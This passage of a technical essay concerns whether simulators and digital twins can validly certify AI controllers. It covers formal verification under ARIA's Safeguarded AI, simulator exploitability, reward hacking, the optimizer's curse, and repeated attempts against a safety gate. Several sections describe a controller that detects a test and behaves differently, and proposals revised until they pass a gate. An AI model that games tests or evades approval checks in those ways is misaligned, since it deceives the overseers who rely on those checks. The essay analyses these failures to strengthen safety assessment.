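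A credibility assessment can lose much of its value if developers then train a controller in the assessed model. Validation data show the size of the model's errors in conditions that earlier operators or test drivers reached with the plant or car, but training can lead a controller into conditions where the errors are larger. Singh and colleagues list overfitting to the sandbox's scenarios among the risks that remain after testing, but none of their fifteen properties measures it. They would give CARLA the same grades whether a driving system had been trained in it or had never run there. Assessors could partly address this by requiring a record of how the controller was trained, along with real-world trials of controllers trained the same way.

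### Approval by proof

Test runs are only a sample, however many there are. If 2,000 independent simulated shifts contain no breach of the temperature limit, the true breach rate in the simulator could still be as high as about 0.15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A plant with three shifts a day runs 1,095 shifts a year, so at that rate it would have one or two breaches a year, even if the simulator matched the plant perfectly.

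Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace such samples with proof, at least for AI systems that could do great harm. In their scheme, a formal model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings (they call this a world model even when people write it by hand), and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability that it fails.

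"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with randomized tests in simulation at level 3 and strong guarantees starting at level 8. It ranks models from 0 to 5. A learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, such as the video simulators for robot arms, is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3.

A simple model of the reactor shows how a proof can cover every case. Suppose the reaction heats the tank by at most 3 °C a minute, a fully open jacket cools it by at least 4 °C a minute, and the controller always opens the jacket fully above 91 °C. If the tank is at 91 °C or below, it can reach at most 94 °C a minute later. If it is between 91 and 94 °C, it falls by at least 4 − 3 = 1 °C over the next minute. In this model, a tank that starts at or below 94 °C therefore never exceeds 94 °C, whatever the exact heat release and however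 long it runs.

The proof uses only one fact about the controller, that it opens the jacket above 91 °C, so the controller could be a neural network whose other decisions nobody understands. Proof also removes one way of exploiting a simulator, because a controller cannot pass by doing well only in the tested cases. Dalrymple made this argument about AI-written software in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), saying that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to game than feedback from test cases.

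### If the model is wrong

Now suppose fouling has cut the jacket's cooling to 2 °C a minute. With the jacket fully open and the reaction at its hottest, the tank warms by 1 °C a minute and passes 95 °C. The proof is still valid, but its premise about the jacket's cooling rate is false.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things, and that accurate data on starting conditions would also be very hard to get.

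Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. By their formula, if the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a controller proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With one-minute steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 95 percent for an eight-hour shift but only 36 percent for a week. A 99.9 percent guarantee for a week would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 in 10 million.

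The formula is sound, but $\varepsilon$ is hard to know because it has to hold for the conditions this controller will create. An error rate measured while human operators ran the plant could be far too low for a controller that runs it differently, and a proof cannot correct the underestimate.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, gives a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be right without being exact, as long as the range of behaviour it allows always includes what the real system does. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation. For example, it might be used to predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its actual value.

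If the modellers assumed only that the reactor's jacket cools by at least 2 °C a minute, the old proof would fail and the verifier would reject the controller. A new controller could also cut the feed above 91 °C, limiting the heating to 1 °C a minute. Above 91 °C, the temperature would then fall by at least 1 °C a minute, and the proof would work again. The plant would lose some output but gain a guarantee that holds despite this much fouling. But if the modellers allowed for a jacket with no cooling at all, even the new controller would fail verification. A wider range of assumed cooling rates is more likely to include the real one, but fewer useful controllers will pass.

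The disagreement is largely about whether models can be both safe and useful in this sense. One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, called the claim that such models are feasible "risible", but liked the idea of using formal tools to add to current safety practice. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The model used three extra springs to approximate the soft rubber of the bat. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she concedes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. A stirred tank is a better candidate for such a limit than most systems, because engineers can measure how much heat its jacket removes. It would be much harder to limit the error in a model of how people respond to an AI system.

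Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that writing a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps because an engineer who reads "at least 4 °C a minute" can test the jacket. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a cautious trial on the plant can expose errors in assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

The last safeguard is a monitor that compares the plant with the model and hands control to a simpler backup controller if the two disagree. For example, the original model predicts that a tank at 92 °C will cool to 91 °C or below within a minute. If the fouled jacket causes the tank to warm to 93 °C instead, the monitor detects the error with 2 °C to spare, and the backup can cut the feed. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is, so monitoring is useful even with a guarantee,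 contrary to the critic's objection. It helps only if the disagreement shows up while the backup can still bring the plant to a safe state.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI systems should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

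In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's revised plan, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely.

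The change affected physical plants most directly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main area for demonstrations. First-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their planned end. Ammann has taken over as director, Dalrymple has become an adviser, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

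ARIA attributes these decisions to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that proofs about physical plants had failed. But they make it less likely that the programme will produce a convincing demonstration on a physical plant. Its best precedent is an earlier American defence programme on software, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A proof about software can work from the code itself, because people wrote the rules it follows, but a proof about a plant depends on quantities that have to be measured, such as the cooling capacity of a fouled jacket.

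Ammann's revised plan still lists industrial process control among possible later uses. Ammann also recognizes that as machines take over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. For a plant, that includes checking the model against measurements, particularly in the conditions a new controller would create.

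## When a simulation prefers the worse controller

A plant's records show how it behaves under the settings its operators chose. A controller searching for a higher yield may try settings they didn't use, and then even a digital twin that matches every recorded measurement can predict an improvement from a change that would make the plant perform worse.

Suppose a second stirred tank runs at a constant temperature $T$, measured in kelvin (350 K is about 77 °C), so that choosing a controller simply means choosing $T$. Its operators have always kept it between 340 and 355 K. From their records, engineers built a twin that predicts the yield, the percentage of raw material that becomes product:

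$$Y_{\text{twin}}(T)=80+0.4\,(T-350)$$

This formula is exactly right within the historical range. Above 355 K, a side reaction starts to destroy the product, and the plant loses a further $0.05(T-355)^2$ percentage points. The twin leaves out this loss because nobody has run the tank that hot.

| Temperature | Yield predicted by the twin | Yield of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 340 K | 76.0 | 76.0 |
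| 350 K | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 355 K | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| 359 K | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| 363 K | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| 375 K | 90.0 | 70.0 |

The owner now lets an optimizer choose any temperature up to 375 K. The predicted yield rises by 0.4 points with every kelvin, so the optimizer picks 375 K. The twin predicts a yield of 90 percent, but the plant's actual yield is 70 percent, lower than any in its records. The plant's real maximum is 82.8 percent at 359 K, so leaving the historical range could have raised the yield by at most 0.8 points, but the optimizer's choice lowered it by 12.

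A ranking test on familiar settings would not have exposed the problem. If the owner had compared controllers at 340, 345, 350 and 355 K, the twin would have scored perfectly, with an SRCC of 1 and an MMRV of 0. The damage also depends on the optimizer's temperature limit. With a limit of 359 K, the optimizer would have found the plant's real optimum, even though the twin overstates the yield there. With a limit of 363 K, the plant would have done as well as before.

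### A definition based on ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, gives this kind of failure a formal definition. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on the plant, and $J_S(\pi)$ the total it can expect in the simulator. The task, including the way of scoring, is the same in both. The simulator is *exploitable* if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

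$$J_P(\pi)>J_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_S(\pi')>J_S(\pi).$$

Two controllers $\pi$ and $\pi'$ form an *inversion* when $\pi$ is better on the plant but $\pi'$ is better in the simulator. In the reactor, 350 K and 375 K form an inversion because the twin predicts 80 percent at 350 K and 90 percent at 375 K, while the plant delivers 80 percent and 70 percent.

Under this definition, a simulator is exploitable if an inversion exists, even if no optimizer ever finds it. *Model exploitation* in the practical sense happens when optimization reaches the policy that the simulator wrongly ranks higher.

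Accuracy is not part of the definition either. The twin's average error between 340 and 375 K is only about 3.8 points, yet a twin that understated the yield by 10 points everywhere would lead to a better choice, because its forecast would peak at 359 K, where the true yield does. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes both cases for learned models. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or behave in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Researchers call the underlying problem *objective mismatch*, because developers train the model to predict well and then use it to choose actions. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys work showing that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions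 chosen with it.

The direction of the error also matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the reactor's twin had been too pessimistic above 355 K, the optimizer would have stayed at 355 K, and the plant would have missed a gain of 0.8 points. An optimistic error over the same temperatures lost the plant 12 points.

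### Failures that look similar

In *reward hacking*, the physics is right but the goal is wrong. The definition above is based on one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares two reward functions instead of two models of the plant. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would value that at 2. The robot would choose the worse plan even if it predicted the results of its cleaning perfectly. An incomplete reward isn't always harmful, though. One that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the owner's preferences.

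Some researchers put flawed rewards and flawed physics in the same category. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. The paper groups this with a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because it counts mistaken assumptions about physics as part of a badly specified task. The two problems can also occur together. In Habitat, the physics wrongly let agents slide along walls, and the scoring formula then undercounted the distance they had travelled.

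Whenever wrong physics makes a simulator rank the worse controller higher, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs a wrong reward that would produce the same ranking with the right physics. An engineer who sees only that a controller did badly therefore can't tell whether the physics or the reward was wrong, but comparing the twin's forecast with the plant's measurement helps. If the twin predicted 90 percent and the plant gave 70, the physics needs correcting. If the twin correctly predicted 70 percent and the controller still got the top score, the reward needs correcting.

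Averaging over repeated runs can reduce random prediction error. If each run of a simulator scatters around the correct yield with a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging 100 independent runs reduces the typical error to 0.3 points. The twin's error at 375 K is 20 points on every run, so averaging would not reduce it. Random scatter can still mislead a company that picks the highest of many noisy scores, a problem called selection bias.

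A controller can also pass a test by detecting it and changing its behavior. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles. Because the cars ran differently on the road, even accurate laboratory measurements could misrepresent their emissions there.

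A reactor controller could do something similar if the twin's sensor readings were unnaturally smooth. It might run the tank at 355 K when the readings were smooth and at 375 K when they were noisy. This controller would pass even if the twin modeled the chemistry perfectly, so the remedy would be to make the test harder to recognize. In model exploitation, the controller doesn't need to recognize the test. The optimizer's controller sets the tank to 375 K in both the twin and the plant, and only the chemistry differs.

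### Why almost any error produces an inversion

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that, on any policy set containing an open subset, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable.

A model is *trivial* if every policy has the same value in it. Two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies the same way, including ties. The theorem covers policies that may act at random, for example by opening a valve with probability 0.7 when the tank is hot and 0.2 when it is cool. Such a policy is a table of probabilities. A set of policies contains an *open subset* if it includes some policy for which every sufficiently small change to the probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all randomized policies contains an open subset, but a shortlist of three controllers does not.

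An example with two adjustments illustrates the reason for this result. Suppose that, near the current policy, a small increase in adjustment $x$ raises the simulated value by 3 units and the plant's value by 1, while the same increase in adjustment $y$ raises the simulated value by 1 and the plant's by 3. These rates of change form the *gradients*, (3, 1) for the simulator and (1, 3) for the plant, which point in the direction in which each value rises fastest. Increasing either adjustment therefore improves both values. But raising $x$ by one step and lowering $y$ by one step changes the simulated value by 3 − 1 = +2 and the plant's by 1 − 3 = −2, so the policies before and after that change form an inversion.

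If two gradients point in different directions, some change to the policy improves one value and worsens the other. To avoid an inversion, the gradients must therefore point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset. In a system with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so gradients that point in the same direction throughout even a small region do so for all randomized policies. Policies with equal value in one model then also have equal value in the other, and any change that improves a policy in one improves it in the other. The two models must therefore rank all policies identically, which contradicts the assumption that they are not equivalent.

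The paper's title makes the theorem sound stronger than it is. By definition, two models that are not equivalent rank some pair of policies differently. The theorem adds only that they must rank some pair in opposite orders, so their differences can't all be cases where one model rates two policies as equal and the other doesn't. This matters in practice because equivalence is a strict condition. A simulator with an arbitrary error is very unlikely to keep its gradient aligned with the plant's at every policy.

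But the inversion may be tiny. If the gradient were (3, 1) in the simulator and (3, 1.1) in the plant, raising $x$ by 1 and lowering $y$ by 2.9 would improve the simulated value by 0.1 and reduce the plant's by 0.19. Nearly every other change of that size would move both values in the same direction.

Restricting the choice to good controllers does not remove the problem. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, because that set contains an open subset. For the same reason, it applies to the set of all policies that choose one action in each state with at least, say, 99 percent probability.

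It does not cover a company that only compares its old controller with a new one, because a finite list may or may not contain an inversion. The reactor's twin would rank 345 and 355 K correctly, but not 355 and 375 K. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any finite set of sufficiently varied policies, every true reward has a non-trivial substitute that never reverses a preference and differs from the true ranking only in which policies are tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that no such guarantee exists for models of the plant and presents this as bad news, but its counterexample is harmless. Whatever the physics, one of its three policies earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one earns something in between. Every simulator therefore ranks them correctly and is safe here. The guarantee fails only because it requires a safe simulator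 whose ranking differs from the plant's, and for these policies no simulator's ranking does.

### How far ahead a wrong model is safe

Since tiny inversions hardly matter, the paper also gives a relaxed definition. A simulator is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies for which

$$J_P(\pi)-J_P(\pi')>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad J_S(\pi')-J_S(\pi)>\varepsilon.$$

Both gaps must be larger than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the reactor, the pair 350 K and 375 K has a gap of 10 points in each direction, and in every other pair at least one gap is 10 points or less. The twin is therefore ε-exploitable for any $\varepsilon$ below 10 points.

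For a controller that makes many decisions in a row, the largest possible inversion depends on the simulator's error per step and on how many steps count. The error per step, $\delta$, is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, measured at the state and action where that share is largest. If the plant moves to state A with probability 0.90 and to state B with probability 0.10, and the simulator uses 0.89 and 0.11, then the share for that action is 0.01.

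The number of steps comes from the *discount factor* $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$ for each step of delay. If a controller earns 1 at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the same as ten steps at full value. In general, this number of steps is $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, called the *effective horizon*.

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's simulated value and its real one. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and the simulator scores rewards correctly, the original bound is $\delta h(h-1)$. The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon $h$ because an early mistake puts the simulation in the wrong state, where it may keep collecting the wrong rewards.

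Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original version overcounts. It allows the simulator to misplace a fresh share $\delta$ of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100 percent. They tracked the overlap between the simulated and real probabilities instead. At least a share $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. This leads to a smaller limit on the error in a policy's value:

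$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

Lobel and Parr also gave an example that reaches this limit exactly. The real system stays in a good state forever and earns 1 at each step. In the model, the system has a probability $\delta$ at each step of moving to a state that earns nothing, where it then stays. With $\delta$ = 0.01, the real value is 11 and the modelled value is 10 for a horizon of 11 steps, but for a horizon of 101 steps they are 101 and 50.5. The original lemma would allow an error of 101 in the second case, so it would not restrict the modelled value.

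The safe horizon follows in a few lines. Suppose two policies form an inversion with both gaps larger than $\varepsilon$. Adding the two gaps gives more than $2\varepsilon$. But the same sum is also the simulator's error on one policy plus its error on the other, and each error is at most $B$. The inversion is therefore possible only if $B$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Setting $B=\varepsilon$ and solving for the horizon gives

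$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon $H$, the simulator is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$, the largest reward a single step can earn, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps when $\delta$ = 0.01 and (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps when $\delta$ = 0.0001. Reducing the error $\delta$ a hundredfold makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long.

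For a controller that acts once a minute, 11 steps take 11 minutes and 101 steps take an hour and 41 minutes. Covering an eight-hour shift of 480 steps with the same tolerance would require a $\delta$ of about 1 in 229,000. But a tolerance of one step's reward is strict for such a long period. If the owner accepted an inversion of 1 percent of the greatest possible total reward, a $\delta$ of about 1 in 47,000 would be enough.

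Within the safe horizon, choosing by simulator score can still select a controller that is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than another on the plant. The relaxed definition counts only gaps larger than $\varepsilon$ in both the simulator and the plant, so it misses cases where two controllers score nearly the same in the simulator but differ by more on the plant. Lobel and Parr's paper shows that a policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the best policy in reality by at most $2B$. For 11 steps and an error of 0.01, that is 2 out of a possible 11.

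### Limits of the mathematics

Both the exploitability theorem and the safe horizon assume finite numbers of states and actions. Temperatures and valve positions vary continuously, and for them $\delta$ can be badly misleading. If the plant always reaches exactly 95.1 °C and the twin always predicts 95.0 °C, their outcome distributions don't overlap, so $\delta$ is 1, as large as if the twin had predicted 20 °C, and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$. Rounding temperatures to whole degrees would make the number of states finite but would also hide small errors near a limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead bounds the errors using the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the predicted and real outcomes are.

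The safe horizon also depends on the simulator's worst error anywhere, $\delta$, which an owner cannot measure in states the plant has never visited. A simulator might be wrong only in a single state that no sensible controller enters, and that state would still determine $\delta$. The worst error is a poor guide to the harm an inversion does, as three artificial examples in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* show. Each example has three states and an effective horizon of ten steps, and its policies differ only in how often they choose one action over another.

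| Simulator | Worst error $\delta$ | Largest actual inversion | Largest inversion the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions blended with 30 percent random ones | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Found by computer search | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Found by computer search | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The simulator with an error of 0.64 produces a much larger inversion than the one with an error of 0.81. The blended simulator makes wrong predictions but still ranks all these policies correctly. The exploitability theorem does not rule this out, because the policies have only one adjustable setting and so the set of them does not contain an open subset.

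Other versions of the simulation lemma replace the worst error with an average. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), the average covers only the states that the policy visits in the simulation, so errors elsewhere do not count. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version whose two parts are the model's error on the data used to build it and the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. In the reactor, the first part is zero, so the problem comes entirely from the second. The survey adds that some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time because errors compound.

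The theorem shows that an inversion exists, but an optimizer may not find it. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about reward hacking. They also note that complex behaviour with a low score and a high real value is less worrying than the reverse, because an optimizer is unlikely to discover it. An optimizer can easily reach the reactor's inversion, because the predicted yield rises steadily up to 375 K. An inversion between two mediocre controllers would do no harm if the optimizer passed over both.

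In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a wrong reward backfires in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They generated a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate substitutes, then optimized each substitute harder and harder. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell. The drop was less severe for short-sighted agents, which fits the idea that a shorter horizon is safer. However, the figure counts even very small drops, and the errors were in the rewards rather than the physics, so it doesn't measure how often optimizers exploit simulators. In robotics, *Back on Track* (2026) reports that keeping the search close to a robot's usual actions reduces the exploitation of a learned model's errors but does not eliminate it.

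## Why more search makes a simulation's verdict less reliable

The reactor's twin overstated the yield at every temperature above 355 K, and the optimizer moved straight into that range. But picking the top scorer can mislead a company even when the simulator's errors average out to zero across candidates, because the top scorer is likely to be one whose score is too high. The more candidates the company compares, the more the top score overestimates performance on average.

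### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten controllers would each give a yield of exactly 80 percent on the plant, but the twin's score for each is off by its own random amount, which stays the same from run to run. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the ten scores is 83.1 percent on average. With 1,000 equally good controllers, the highest score averages 86.5 percent, but the plant would still yield 80 percent whichever one the company installed.

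Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal (following the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the winner's average overestimate depends only on σ and the number of candidates:

| Candidates compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
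| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and even a million candidates would bring the figure only to about 4.9σ.

The overestimate is smaller when the candidates' real values differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. For three candidates, it is 0.85σ when they are equally good, 0.54σ when their real values are 1σ apart, and 0.21σ when they are 2σ apart. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave much lower figures for unequal candidates, which their 2007 correction attributed to a mistake in their simulation.

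A simulator error that raises every controller's score by the same amount, as a wrong coolant temperature might, does not add to the overestimate caused by selecting the best scorer. It can still make a controller pass when it should fail.

Selection can account for much of the disappointment that people blame on biased forecasts. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 decisions about transport projects, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. The chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. They attributed only about 24 percent of this overrun to a general tendency to underestimate costs, and the rest to choosing alternatives whose estimates happened to be too low. This split depends on their statistical model, because nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

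### Correcting the winner's score

A company can correct the winner's score if it knows roughly how much the controllers really differ and how large the simulator's errors are. Let the controllers' real values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If the real values and the errors are both normal and independent of each other, a controller with score $x$ has an expected real value of

$$m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m).$$

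With $s=1$ and $\sigma=2$, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. The best of 100 scores is on average 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6 points above the mean. On average, a fifth of that lead carries over to the plant, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the winner's expected lead there is 1.1 points. With 1,000 controllers, the winner's expected lead is 7.2 points in the simulator and 1.4 on the plant. More search finds a better controller in this example, but the expected gap between its score and its performance on the plant widens from 4.5 points to 5.8.

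The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, likewise separates the error in the winner's estimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong candidate. In the example with 100 controllers, the error is 4.5 points but the loss is only 1.4, because the best controller's true lead is 2.5 and the chosen one's is 1.1.

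A company can tolerate an inflated score if it only wants a good controller, but the inflation matters if it uses the simulator as a judge, because it then compares the score with a pass mark. If the pass mark were a lead of 3 points, the winner would usually pass easily in the simulator and then fall short on the plant.

When the simulator's error is larger for some controllers than for others, the correction can also change their ranking. Suppose controller X stays within the validated region, where σ is 0.5, and leads by 1.5 points in the simulator. Controller Y runs the plant in a new way, for which σ is 2, and leads by 3 points. Their expected real leads are 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so X is the better choice. A ranking by raw score favours controllers whose results the simulator predicts badly.

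Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This objection is serious for a new AI controller, because nobody can estimate $s$ or σ well until similar controllers have run on the plant.

### Simulation optimization bias

Roboticists found the same effect when they trained policies in simulation. Engineers rarely know a robot's exact mass, friction or delays, so some draw many plausible versions of the simulator and train the policy to do well on average across them, a method called *domain randomization*. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) showed in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that the best average score is still too high.

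Let $J(\theta)$ be the average score of policy $\theta$ over all plausible versions of the simulator, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average over the $n$ versions that the engineers happened to draw. For any policy chosen in advance, $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is right on average. But the highest score in a given draw is at least as high as the score of any particular policy:

$$\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')\ \ge\ \hat J_n(\theta).$$

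Averaging both sides over all possible draws gives $\mathbb E[\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')]\ge J(\theta)$. This holds for every policy, including the best one, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta J(\theta)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The left side is the *simulation optimization bias*. In words, the mean of the maximum is never smaller than the maximum of the mean.

As an example, suppose the reactor's cooling jacket is equally likely to be clean or fouled, and three controllers score as follows:

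| | Clean jacket | Fouled jacket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Controller B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Controller C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best average is 6. If the engineers draw one simulator, the top score is always 10, so the bias is 4, and the controller they choose really averages 5. If they draw two, half the time both have the same kind of jacket and the top score is 10. Otherwise, C has the top score, which is 6. The mean top score is therefore 8, and the bias falls to 2. With three simulators, the bias is 1.5. Muratore and colleagues proved that the expected top score never rises as the number of simulators grows.

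They could not calculate the bias directly, so they estimated how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one. Their procedure trains a candidate policy on a few random simulators. It then trains 20 reference policies, starting from the candidate and using a new set of simulators for each, and measures how much each one outperforms the candidate on that set. Large differences suggest that the candidate fits its training simulators too closely. The procedure uses these differences to calculate an upper limit on the average shortfall, at roughly 95 percent confidence. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, training continues with more simulators.

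The team tried this on two laboratory devices, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each time step earned a reward of at most 1, and training episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps for the ball and 2,500 for the pole. The final limits were 46.42 for the ball and 55.14 for the pole, below the thresholds of 50 and 60. On the real devices, policies trained with randomization mostly worked. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the real devices they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole.

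These results are stronger evidence for randomization than for the stopping rule. EPOpt, an existing method used for comparison, also trained on randomized simulators but had no such rule, and the team grouped it with the methods that mostly transferred. The rule also assumes that the real device lies within the range of the simulators. All the policies showed a larger gap between simulation and reality on the cart-pole, which the team attributed to effects missing from the model, such as wear on a plastic gear. Drawing more simulators cannot remove this kind of error, because they all share it.

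### Rare, large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but they are often more common in physical models. The reactor's twin, for example, was exactly right up to 355 K but off by 20 points at 375 K. Errors are *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are much more common than a normal distribution would predict, and such errors can make further search harmful even if they average zero.

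Suppose the controllers' real values again have a standard deviation of 1. The simulator is accurate for 99 controllers in 100, with σ = 0.5, but σ is 20 for the hundredth. The standard deviation of the errors over all controllers is about 2.1, almost the same as in the earlier example. The table compares the winner's average lead in the two cases.

| Candidates | Normal errors: lead in simulator | Normal errors: lead on plant | Rare large errors: lead in simulator | Rare large errors: lead on plant |
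|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 30 | 0.1 |

With 10 or 100 candidates, the company does better with the second simulator, because it is usually more accurate. But 1,000 candidates include about ten with the large error, and one of those almost always scores highest. Its lead comes almost entirely from that error, so the company does about as well as it would by choosing a controller at random.

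A lead of 30 points is suspicious when real leads rarely exceed 3. Correcting for selection with the right error distribution would also reject that winner. But a company that checked 100 randomly chosen controllers on the plant would have a 37 percent chance of finding no large errors. If it found none, it would conclude that σ was about 0.5 and trust the simulator far too much.

### Searching against a gate

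A company might train its controller in one simulator and use another only to approve or reject the controller's proposals. The controller can still search for proposals that pass the second simulator if it can revise and resubmit rejected ones, as the optimizer does in Cruzes's data-centre system.

Suppose only 1 proposal in 20 is safe, and the gate is wrong 5 percent of the time for safe and unsafe proposals alike. If the controller has one attempt per cycle, an unsafe action gets through in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 percent of cycles. This rises to about 20 percent with up to five attempts and to 50 percent with unlimited attempts, although the gate's accuracy on each proposal is unchanged. These figures assume independent errors. If each retry only slightly varies the previous proposal, the gate will tend to repeat its previous answer, and retries will add less risk.

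The scores of actions that pass the gate also tend to overstate their real margins. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate this bias for accepted candidates in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their result can be applied to a gate whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If an action's real margin is σ on the wrong side of the limit, the gate passes it about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, it has overstated the margin by about 1.5σ on average.

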